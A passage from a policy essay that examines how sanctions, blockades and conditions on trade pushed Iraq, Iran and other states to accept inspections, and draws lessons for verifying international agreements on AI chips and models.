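aS > V + E.

If, for illustration, the leaders saw one chance in twenty of relief, the harm to them from sanctions would have to exceed 20 × (V + E). By 1998 V was fairly small, because the weapons were gone and Saddam could only hope to revive them later. But E included the danger that an inspection would help someone kill him. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

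In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. In September the Council responded by suspending its regular reviews of the sanctions, according to UNSCOM. The suspension was meant as pressure, but it removed a route to sanctions relief, which the Iraqi government had already stopped believing it would get. In November Iraq backed down under threat of attack, then obstructed the inspectors again. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. Obeidi recalled that the bombing was intended to force full cooperation but had the opposite effect in Baghdad. Iraq now said it would discuss monitors only after the sanctions were lifted, according to the Arms Control Association.

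Iraq also defied inspectors because the embargo was hurting it less, though this cause is hard to separate from the first. From late 1996, the UN's Oil-for-Food programme let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds on approved civilian goods, to relieve the severe hardship the embargo had caused. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the team that searched the country after the invasion, reports in *Regime Strategic Intent* that the programme rescued the economy and that Iraq found ways to profit from it. Those profits, together with smuggling and private trade deals with other governments, brought in about $11 billion outside UN control by 2003. Iraq therefore had less to lose by refusing inspectors in 1998 than it would have had in 1993. Saddam and his advisers also did not believe that sanctions would be lifted, and the recordings suggest that this mattered more, because they were complaining about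 it as early as August 1991, when the embargo was at its tightest.

For almost four years, the sanctions stayed in place and no UN weapons inspector entered Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a panel that the Council set up in 1999 found that "the bulk" of the banned programmes had gone. The panel still recommended that monitoring resume in a more intrusive form, but left the Council to work out how to get Iraq to agree. That December, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated, but Iraq refused.

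Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, when President George W. Bush was threatening war. In November the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and gave inspectors immediate access to any site, including palaces. The embargo explains little of Iraq's decision, because the Council had already freed most civilian trade in May. Pauly concedes that his theory fails here, since Iraq gave way without any believable promise of relief, though it also had no stockpiles to lose. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, later said that letting the inspectors in had been a "key indicator" that Iraq did not hold large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004).

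The inspectors had about four months. They found missiles that flew some 30 kilometres beyond the permitted range, and Iraq had begun destroying them when the invasion started. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) observed that the UN's picture of the weapons programmes on the eve of the war was close to what searchers later found. So the threat of invasion got the inspectors access, and with it they reached roughly the right conclusions. By then the Bush administration had more or less decided on war, and its last demand was that Saddam leave the country.

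### Did sanctions contain Iraq?

The Iraq Survey Group could search anywhere and question captured officials, so its findings are the best available account of what Iraq actually had. It found that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to revive it had declined since. Iraq had also destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not made more. The biological programme lasted longer. Iraq destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 but kept expanding Al Hakam, a plant designed to make biological agents, until 1994, and seems to have given up the programme only in late 1995, so UNSCOM's suspicions were reasonable for at least the first four years.

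The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan. This makes the American position easier to understand than it is from the recordings alone. A government that believed he meant to rearm had a reason to keep the embargo however fully he complied.

Lopez and Cortright base their case for sanctions on the same record, arguing that the embargo contained Iraq by depriving it of both money and parts. Estimates of the government's lost oil income run as high as $250 billion. Iraqi military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. In 1995 a tip from Israeli intelligence let the CIA intercept 115 missile gyroscopes in Jordan. Over ten years, a multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 ships in the northern Gulf. In practice the embargo included a partial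 blockade, so any estimate of what sanctions alone could do has to account for the naval force.

There is good evidence that Iraq could not rearm on a large scale, but it is less clear whether containment would have lasted. Lopez and Cortright think that the May 2002 reform, which kept the controls on weapons and sensitive goods while freeing other trade, could have held indefinitely. The Survey Group thought that Iraq had come close to escaping the embargo in practice by the end of 1999, and it traced at least 380 imported missile engines, most of them bought after the inspectors left. *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq* (Cortright and Lopez, August 1999) had called for suspension because the harms "far outweigh the current gains". The two articles by Cortright and Lopez are compatible if the reform fixed the problems of 1999, but the reformed system was tested for less than a year before the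 war.

Containment is a form of denial, so it conflicted with the coercion needed to get inspectors in. The United States kept the oil embargo in place to contain Iraq, so it could not offer to lift the embargo in exchange for cooperation. Under Resolution 687, passed in 1991, the Council could have let Iraq sell oil freely while keeping the ban on arms. Saddam might then have spent the money on smuggling weapons parts, and no one knows whether monitors inside the country would have caught him.

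### Proving that software is gone

A government accused of hiding an AI system could be in a worse position than Iraq's, because AI systems are harder to count than missiles and bombs. UN inspectors accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 long-range Scud missiles. Biological bombs were harder to account for. Iraq had declared 157, and even with the country under occupation, the Survey Group could conclude only that Iraq had destroyed at least 132.

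The owner of an AI model can delete it in front of an inspector and keep another copy on a drive elsewhere, and deletion leaves no wreckage to dig up. If a coalition offered to end a chip embargo once inspectors certified that a country had erased every copy of a forbidden model, no honest inspector could sign the certificate. The country would be in roughly the same position as Iraq in 1996, unable to prove what it had destroyed, and would have even less chance of finding the missing records.

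The permanent monitoring that Iraq accepted in 1993 suggests a better kind of demand. It covered factories that could make weapons in future, so it could be useful while the dispute over old weapons continued. The AI equivalent would be to monitor chips and data centres, and to tie sanctions relief to whether inspectors can get in and whether the chip counts match. A hidden copy of a model does nothing until someone runs it, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Monitoring chips would therefore probably catch a secret training programme but could easily miss a small team using a stolen or hidden model.

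The timing of an agreement also matters. Baker points out that Iraq came close to a bomb before 1991 while under inspection, and that governments strengthened nuclear verification as a result. By then Iraq already had past weapons work to hide. An AI agreement that began early could require laboratories to keep their training records and to delete large models only with a witness present. It could also promise not to punish late admissions about anything that happened before the records began. Iraq had no such promise in 1995, and its most honest disclosures led to a tougher investigation.

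## Iran, 2006 to 2026: an inspection deal, its collapse and a naval blockade

Iraq could get relief from its embargo only if the Security Council voted for it. In 2015 the United States, five other powers and the European Union offered Iran automatic relief once inspectors confirmed that it had taken certain steps. For about five years Iran then gave inspectors wider access than any other country did. By December 2026 the arrangement had collapsed, the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, and inspectors could visit only one power station.

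### How the pressure grew

Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to 3 to 5% and a bomb needs about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Other governments were therefore alarmed in 2002, when they learned that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz.

In February 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. In response, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit places a country has not declared as nuclear sites. Iran had applied the protocol voluntarily since December 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), so the first result of the pressure was less access for inspectors. By 2010 the Council had adopted six resolutions. They demanded that Iran suspend all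 enrichment, banned sales to it of nuclear, missile and heavy military equipment, and froze the assets of named people and companies, but they did not restrict its oil trade.

The United States and the EU targeted Iran's oil exports. Under a US law of December 2011, foreign banks that handled oil payments to Iran's central bank could lose access to the American financial system unless their countries kept cutting their purchases of Iranian oil. In March 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange international payments, disconnected the Iranian banks that the EU had blacklisted. The EU's own ban on Iranian oil took full effect in July. From early 2013 the remaining buyers had to hold their payments in local accounts, and Iran could spend that money only on goods from the buyer's country.

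Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and its crude production fell from about 3.6 million to 2.7 million. The economy shrank by roughly 7% in the year to March 2013, according to estimates made at the time. Bad economic management explains some of that contraction, but hardly explains the loss of oil sales. Meanwhile, the nuclear programme grew from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to nearly 20,000 in 2014, according to NTI's *Iran Deal Never Expires* (2018).

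### Sanctions, a concession and an election

Iran signed an interim deal in November 2013, sixteen months after the EU's oil ban took effect. The sanctions may have contributed, but Iran had also changed its president that year, and the United States had changed its demand.

Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to get the sanctions lifted, and his ministers negotiated much faster than their predecessors. However, Iranian officials had begun secret talks with the United States in Oman in 2012, under President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had the final word on the nuclear programme and stayed in office throughout. The election therefore explains the speed of the deal better than it explains Iran's willingness to bargain. The sanctions also affected the election, since they had helped to cause the slump during which Iranians voted.

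The American concession on enrichment is harder to dismiss. In March 2005, before any UN sanctions, Iran offered Britain, France and Germany a permanent inspection presence at its enrichment plants if it could run a limited programme. The three countries refused because they and the United States wanted no enrichment in Iran at all. In 2013 American officials told Iran they could accept a small programme, and the 2015 deal allowed enrichment up to 3.67%.

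So before the heavy sanctions began, Iran had already been willing to give inspectors a good deal of access in exchange for permission to enrich uranium. But in 2005 it had very few centrifuges to give up. In 2015 it agreed to run only 5,060 of its nearly 20,000 centrifuges and to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. Sanctions were probably a major reason for those cuts.

Under the condition for compliance that applied to Iraq, *aS* > *V* + *E*, the sanctions and the concession could both have been necessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.7, that *E*, the loss from exposure, is 15, and that *V* is 90 for ending all enrichment but 40 for limiting it. If the sanctions of 2010 did 50 units of harm, relief was worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 to Iran, less than the 40 + 15 = 55 it would lose by accepting the limits. If the oil sanctions raised the harm to 100, relief was worth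 70, enough for Iran to accept the limits but not a complete ban, under which it would lose 105.

The equivalent concession in AI would let a target keep training models below an agreed limit, under inspection. MIRI's drafts allow some training, but their limit is far below the scale at which leading companies already train, so those companies would see it as closer to the ban on enrichment than to the compromise that replaced it.

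### What Iran opened

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, publishes the annex that lists Iran's nuclear commitments. The main rights it gave inspectors were these:

| Access | Duration |
|---|---|
| Daily visits, on request, to the enrichment buildings at Natanz | 15 years |
| Continuous monitoring of centrifuges in storage | 15 years |
| Electronic seals and instruments that measure enrichment as it happens | 15 years or longer |
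| Counting of the main centrifuge parts, and monitoring of the machines that make them | 20 years |
| Tracking of all uranium ore concentrate until it reaches the conversion plant | 25 years |
| Designs of any new nuclear facility as soon as Iran decides to build it | As long as its basic inspection agreement is in force |

Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again, to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors, and to give them long-term visas and offices at nuclear sites. To build a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have needed a secret supply of ore and centrifuge parts as well as a hidden building. Proposals to track AI chips from the factory to the data centre rely on the same reasoning.

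Access to undeclared sites was slower. If Iran's explanation of a suspicious site did not satisfy the IAEA, the two had 14 days from the IAEA's request for access to agree on a solution. A commission of the deal's eight participants then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. The process could take 24 days, whereas MIRI's drafts would allow 24 hours. The delay was tolerable for Iran's nuclear program because uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, but an AI company could erase its computing logs within hours.

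Inspectors used these rights heavily. They carried out 402 site visits and 25 snap inspections in the first year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Yukiya Amano, who then led the IAEA, said that they had put about 2,000 seals on material and equipment and spent a combined 3,000 days a year in Iran. That averages about eight inspectors a day, which fits the six to 12 that diplomats described to the Los Angeles Times (2017). In Iran Watch's *Iran is Implementing Nuclear-related JCPOA Commitments*, Amano said that about half of the surveillance images the agency collected worldwide came from Iran. He also said that his staff had reached every place they needed to see, though the agency kept the details of many visits confidential.

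### What Iran got, and how it could lose it

Iran had to remove centrifuges and ship out most of its enriched uranium before it got sanctions relief. In January 2016 Amano confirmed in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Iran* that it had taken the required steps. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, his report ended the earlier UN sanctions without another vote, so no permanent member could block relief as the United States had done over Iraq. The EU dropped its oil ban, the United States suspended its secondary sanctions on oil and banking, and Iran regained tens of billions of dollars in frozen oil money. Its oil exports were back above 2 million barrels a day within the year. But most American companies still could not trade with Iran, and many large foreign banks stayed away.

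The same resolution contained a way to bring the UN sanctions back, which became known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously breaking it. The old sanctions would then return at midnight Greenwich time, 30 days after the notice, unless the Council had passed a resolution *continuing* the relief.

A veto normally blocks sanctions, but under snapback it would restore them, because the Council was voting on whether to keep the sanctions relief. If Britain complained, it could veto the resolution and bring the sanctions back even if Russia had rallied every other member to Iran's side.

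This made it safer for Western governments to lift sanctions early, since they would not need Russian or Chinese consent to restore them. It also meant that any one Western permanent member could end Iran's relief at any time. The resolution protected existing contracts from retroactive penalties, and it recorded Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal. It did not prevent the United States from restoring its own sanctions, which had done far more economic damage than the UN's.

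Snapback might suit an AI agreement like MIRI's November draft, which gives the United States and China a veto each. If members had agreed beforehand to suspend certain chip controls and to vote periodically on extending the suspension, either country could restore the controls by vetoing an extension. It could also do this to punish the other over something unrelated to AI, so the rule would need a narrow definition of a breach and perhaps a finding by inspectors before anyone could invoke it.

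### More pressure, less access

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Amano had told the IAEA's board that Iran was carrying out its commitments and that the deal's failure would be "a great loss for nuclear verification" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA confirms Iranian cooperation*). The table, drawn mostly from IAEA reports, shows what happened to inspectors' access afterwards.

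| Date | Event | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal and begins restoring sanctions | Unchanged for almost three years |
| February 2021 | Iran stops the extra monitoring | Declared sites only; no visits under the Additional Protocol or to centrifuge workshops |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites | None; the IAEA withdraws its inspectors for their safety |
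| September 2025 | Iran agrees new inspection procedures in Cairo; UN sanctions return | Inspectors go back to many undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones |
| November 2025 | The IAEA's board demands an account of Iran's uranium | Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | Inspections stop |
| June to November 2026 | Interim deal, then a renewed blockade | Bushehr power station only |

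Secretary of State Mike Pompeo set out twelve demands in May 2018. He wanted inspectors to have unqualified access to every site in Iran, but also wanted Iran to end all enrichment, limit its missiles and stop supporting armed groups abroad. By most estimates, the restored sanctions cut Iran's oil exports to less than half a million barrels a day by late 2019, well below their 2013 low.

They gained inspectors no extra access. Iran waited a year, then broke the limits on its uranium one after another without restricting the inspectors. In December 2020, after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, its parliament passed a law that would reduce monitoring unless sanctions relief came within weeks. Relief did not come, and Iran reduced monitoring in February 2021. Two months later it began enriching uranium to 60%. In June 2022 it responded to criticism from the IAEA's board by removing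 27 cameras.

The years from 2018 to 2021 are the closest Iran's case comes to a test of economic pressure alone. The target was the same as in 2013 and the loss of oil exports was greater, but the United States was now demanding more and had just abandoned a deal that Iran was keeping. In the model, *V* had risen and *a* had fallen. Iranian leaders may also have been waiting for the 2020 American election, so the result might have been different if they had expected the pressure to last. Still, Iran had found that it could put pressure on the other side by withdrawing access in stages.

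### The strikes and snapback

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have not seen that uranium since. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

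Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process on 28 August, less than two months before their right to use it would expire. They offered to delay it if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all the country's declared sites, including the bombed ones. The three governments judged that this was not enough. The Security Council failed to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*), and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

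The threat of snapback, which came with a short list of demands and a deadline, got a written promise of access from Iran in less than two weeks, but the sanctions achieved much less once they were back in force. The IAEA (2025) said in November that its inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites. But according to an agency report described by the Arms Control Association, Iran took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board adopted a new resolution demanding information about the uranium.

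Snapback had also undone the earlier compromise. The restored UN resolutions demanded more of Iran, because they require it to suspend all enrichment, but they added little economic pressure. American sanctions were already in force, and Chinese buyers were taking most of Iran's oil despite them. Iran may never have meant to open the bombed sites and may have signed in Cairo only to gain time. Britain, France and Germany could have tested this by extending the deadline for a few months, though they would have had to ask Russia and China for a new resolution.

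### The blockade of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which ships carry much of the world's oil and gas. After talks in Islamabad failed, the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April. The blockade involved more than 10,000 personnel and over a dozen warships, according to ABC News' *From the sea and the air* (2026).

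The United States suspended the blockade in June under an interim agreement to end the war. On 22 June Vice President JD Vance said that Iran would let inspectors return, which he called "a major milestone". The next day Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans to let them into the bombed sites, as Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported. The agreement stalled, and the blockade resumed on 14 July. It applies to ships of every flag at all Iranian ports and oil terminals, though neutral ships may pass through the strait to other countries, as Defense News' *US to begin enforcing maritime blockade on Iran on Tuesday* (2026) explains. In November the United States set up a task force to disrupt trade over Iran's land borders and the Caspian Sea.

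The blockade has stopped nearly all of Iran's oil exports by sea, which sanctions never did. Since July, Iran has produced about half as much oil as before the war, and 43 million barrels are stuck inside the blockade area, according to figures from the data firm Kpler cited in *Iran Is Being Forced to Do the Unthinkable* (Carlin, 2026). The US commander in the region put the value of the blocked crude at $25 billion or more by October. *'We have no money.'* (Ma, 2026), whose headline quotes President Masoud Pezeshkian, reports that the government has left state workers and pensioners unpaid, started rolling blackouts and cut supplies of cheap flour in seven of 31 provinces.

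Consumer prices in the month to 21 November were 85.8% higher than a year earlier, and a dollar cost about 3 million rials, according to The Times of Israel's *'Break the blockade'*. The bombing has also damaged power stations and fuel supplies, so the blockade can't account for all of this. Iran is also not obviously close to collapse. Its central bank governor said in late November that the country could pay for basic goods and medicine for months, The Times of Israel reported, and the experts Ma cites don't think the protests threaten the government's hold on power.

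### Why Iran still refuses inspectors

None of this has given inspectors access to the damaged sites. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said on 15 November that inspectors would stay out until the war had permanently ended and the United States had met Iran's conditions. He suggested that the agency's request was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry", according to The Straits Times' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*. Iran's position had not changed by early December.

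Gharibabadi has a self-serving reason to say this, but the worry is reasonable. Inspectors at a bombed site would learn which tunnels had survived and where the uranium was, and Trump has repeatedly said that he is considering new strikes. The harm from exposure, *E*, is much greater when the countries demanding an inspection might bomb whatever it finds. Iranian state media reported in August that Iran's atomic energy chief had asked for an agreed protocol for inspecting sites under wartime conditions (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). A credible promise not to attack inspected sites would help more than a protocol.

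Iran has also kept inspectors out of sites that were not bombed, so the danger at bombed sites doesn't fully explain its refusal. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes did not affect, three of them reactor units at Bushehr. It said in its June 2026 report that it had received no information about the other ten and had not been able to enter them. Iran could have opened some of those without revealing bomb damage, which suggests that it is also holding back access to bargain with later.

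The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and FDD does not expect them to support new penalties (*IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026). At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

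The IAEA can still observe some of Iran's programme, relying heavily on commercial satellite pictures, which can show construction but not how much uranium is in a tunnel. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council on 27 October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the bombed facilities since June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). Earlier in the year, satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 60%, but the agency could only write to Iran and ask to visit.

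Inspectors used to know how much uranium Iran had because they followed it with seals, cameras and regular measurements. They lost track of it a year and a half ago, and even if Iran relents, they would have to reconstruct the missing period from Iran's own records. A similar break in monitoring AI chips could be worse, because a state can move chips in ordinary lorries and they leave no radioactive traces.

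### How much the blockade can tell us

The blockade is a poor test of whether economic pressure can open secret sites, mainly because Iran has no particular reason to expect that admitting inspectors would end the blockade. The United States imposed it in response to the closure of Hormuz. Iran has offered to reopen the strait within two days if the United States lifts the blockade and oil sanctions, releases frozen assets and ends the war on all fronts, but it wants to postpone nuclear talks. The United States wants the strait reopened and has also sought inspections and the removal of the enriched uranium.

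The war makes it even harder to draw lessons from this case. Bombing gave Iran a strong reason to refuse inspectors and also did some of the economic damage, so it could make the blockade look either less or more effective than it was. Iran can also fight back, and it has stepped up its attacks on shipping and threatened to break the blockade. A coalition that stopped selling AI chips to a country it was not bombing would face a different situation.

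It may also be too early to judge the renewed blockade. The oil sanctions of 2012 had been in force for more than a year before Iran signed the interim deal, but the renewed blockade had lasted less than five months by early December. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, expects Iran to wait until after January before trying to break the blockade, to see whether the Democrats who won control of Congress in November will stop funding the war. If Iran does let inspectors back in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the blockade, the bombing or the terms of a peace deal persuaded it, just as it is still hard to tell how much the invasion of Iraq influenced Libya's decision to disarm.

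## Making inspection a condition of trade

Iraq and Iran lost trade and then had to guess whether admitting inspectors would restore it. A government can instead announce its terms in advance, through a standing rule that only those who accept inspection may buy a certain good, sell in its market or raise money there. It can apply the rule to every country alike.

In the earlier model, such a rule should raise both *p*, the chance that refusing will hurt the target, and *a*, the chance that complying will bring relief. The seller carries out its threat by not selling, and its own companies will press it to resume sales once the buyer complies. Accepting a rule that binds everyone is also less embarrassing for a government than accepting a demand addressed to it by name. But the same companies will also lobby for exceptions, and a rival supplier may sell without asking for inspection.

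### Nuclear reactors and fuel

Until the late 1970s, a country that bought a reactor usually had to admit inspectors only to that reactor. It could build a similar one nearby and keep inspectors out. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 changed this for American exports. It barred sales of reactors and fuel to any country, other than the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, unless the IAEA inspected all of that country's peaceful nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself or bought elsewhere. The Act also applied to existing customers after a grace period of about two years.

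The United States agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, but India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, refused to open its other nuclear sites to inspectors. President Jimmy Carter used a waiver in the Act to approve two more fuel shipments in 1980, and the Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46. France later took over the supply. Argentina chose a West German reactor over a cheaper Canadian one in 1979, partly because Canada wanted inspectors at all of Argentina's nuclear sites and West Germany did not.

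The main exporters closed much of this gap in April 1992, after inspectors in Iraq discovered how much a country could hide while the IAEA visited its declared sites. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting governments coordinate their rules, agreed that members would require inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities before signing new contracts, though existing contracts could continue. China joined the group in 2004 and has kept building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that it had promised them before it joined.

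The suppliers' rule also provides a penalty that the inspectors lack. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA can only refer a country to the Security Council. An exporter can stop selling without waiting for a Council vote.

It is hard to show that the 1992 rule brought in many reluctant countries, because most had already joined the NPT. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection of all their nuclear sites in December 1991, four months before the suppliers agreed on the rule. Germany, which supplied both, had announced in 1990 that it would start to require such inspections, so the prospect of losing supplies may have helped. But both countries had also returned to civilian rule and were winding down their rivalry. India, Pakistan and Israel, which already had nuclear weapons or were close to building them, stayed out of the treaty.

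In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule. The United States had lobbied for the exemption because it wanted closer ties with India as a counterweight to China. India kept its weapons, but in return for the exemption it divided its nuclear sites into civilian and military ones, accepted a version of the Additional Protocol and promised to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to permanent inspection. Six of the 14 were already subject to inspection under their supply contracts, so the deal added eight reactors.

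Critics objected that India had received most of the benefits of NPT membership without giving up its bombs, and that imported fuel would free its own uranium for making more. Still, the ban had put some pressure on India. A uranium shortage had kept its reactors running well below capacity, and India opened eight more reactors to inspection to end the shortage. A large country might make an AI exporter a similar offer, opening its commercial data centres to inspection but not its military ones. Accepting would give inspectors more access than they have today, but it would leave the most worrying sites closed, and other countries would ask for the same terms, as Pakistan did after 2008.

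### Chemicals and the ozone layer

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts trade with countries that haven't joined and so haven't accepted its inspections. Members may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, to non-members. Since April 2000 the convention has also banned trade with non-members in Schedule 2 chemicals, which are closely related to weapons but have some industrial uses. Members may still export Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, if the buyer's government certifies what they are for and promises not to pass them on.

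The trade rule seems to have influenced the United States. When the Senate was divided over ratification in 1997, the main American chemical industry association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Membership has since grown from 87 countries to 193, though many of the newcomers had hardly any chemical industry to protect. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still not members, and other governments suspect each of them of having had chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack.

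More evidence exists about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and aerosols. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in January 1990 and exporting to them in January 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals, and to consider banning products made with them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs.

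South Korea was the most important country that these rules seem to have persuaded to join the treaty. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), it made 52% of the ozone-damaging chemicals it used in 1990 and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty put its sales to America and Europe at risk. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later, the members decided against a ban on goods made with CFCs, because customs officers often could not tell whether a factory had used them. By then, the threat of such a ban had apparently already helped to persuade South Korea to join.

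China and India had less to fear from the trade bans and expected their own use of CFCs to grow quickly. They made clear they would join only if richer countries helped pay for the change. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, initially of $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to cover China and India. Membership then rose quickly. The OECD thinks the money brought in the two largest holdouts, after which the shrinking market outside the treaty gave nearly everyone else a reason to join. It also says nobody can separate the effect of the trade bans from those of the fund, the ten-year grace period for developing countries and growing public alarm. By 2009 every country had ratified the protocol, according to the WTO.

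*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* looks for the same effect across 647 environmental treaties and finds that those with more trade restrictions later attracted more members. For example, members of a tuna treaty restricted imports of fish caught by ships registered elsewhere. Shipowners lost their best markets, and Belize, Honduras and Panama were among the countries that reformed their fishing rules and joined. The pattern across all 647 treaties is weaker evidence, because governments may put trade rules into the treaties they care most about, which might have gained members anyway. The paper also acknowledges that an earlier study disputes whether the trade bans made countries more likely to join the Montreal Protocol.

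The ozone treaty is an optimistic guide to AI for two reasons. First, industry found substitutes for CFCs faster and more cheaply than it had predicted, so *V*, the value of carrying on without restrictions, was small. Second, China and India, the countries most like today's AI powers, wanted payment as well as market access.

Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the members can let a non-member trade normally if it follows the phase-out rules and submits data to prove it. An AI agreement would need a similar provision for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but cannot join UN treaties.

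### Banks and blacklists

The United States has also made disclosure a condition of receiving American investment income. Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, foreign banks must identify and report accounts that belong to American taxpayers. If a bank refuses, anyone who pays it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30% and send the money to the US tax authority. A payer that fails to withhold the tax is liable for it.

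Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank receives $200 million a year in such payments and that reporting would cost it $5 million. Refusing to report would cost it $60 million a year. It could not avoid this loss by waiting for American officials to lose interest, because its own business partners would be deducting the money.

Many banks could not comply without breaking privacy laws at home, so they pressed their governments for a solution. More than 100 governments have made agreements with the United States. Most of these let banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the information on. Washington broke off its talks with Russia in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea, but the Russian parliament then passed a law that let Russian banks report to the Americans anyway. The United States sends other countries much less information than it receives, and they have put up with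 this because their banks can hardly avoid using dollars.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing but cannot impose taxes, publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses and a "blacklist" of the worst cases. It gives each listed country a set of tasks, and assessors visit to check the results before the FATF removes the country from the list. Pakistan went onto the grey list in 2018, completed 34 tasks, and came off in 2022 after the assessors visited.

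Banks may enforce a blacklist themselves. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that a list shifts money when investors trust whoever compiles it and the listed countries are competing for capital. She finds that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. Passing such a law is much easier than giving inspectors access, because a country can pass a law without enforcing it.

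A working paper by Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questions whether market pressure is why governments respond to the blacklists. Its results agree with earlier findings that cast doubt on this explanation. If they are right, governments may be responding to diplomatic pressure or embarrassment instead. The difference would matter for a public list of countries that refuse AI inspections. Lenders and insurers could make data centres more expensive to build in a listed country, but if the FATF's lists work mainly through embarrassment, a government proud of its independence in AI might not care.

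### How American inspectors got into Chinese audits

The closest precedent involving China is in accounting. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, to inspect the auditors of companies that sell shares in the United States. Its inspectors read the working papers behind an audit and question the people who did it. They inspect auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China kept them out, citing state secrets and sovereignty. Chinese regulators had been discussing the problem with the board since at least 2012, according to Zhang in the South China Morning Post (SCMP).

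In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, revealed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the act, the PCAOB would decide each year whether a foreign government was preventing full inspections of auditors. If it was, according to the SEC, the American stock market regulator, companies that used auditors there would have to make extra disclosures. After three such years in a row, the SEC would have to ban trading in their shares.

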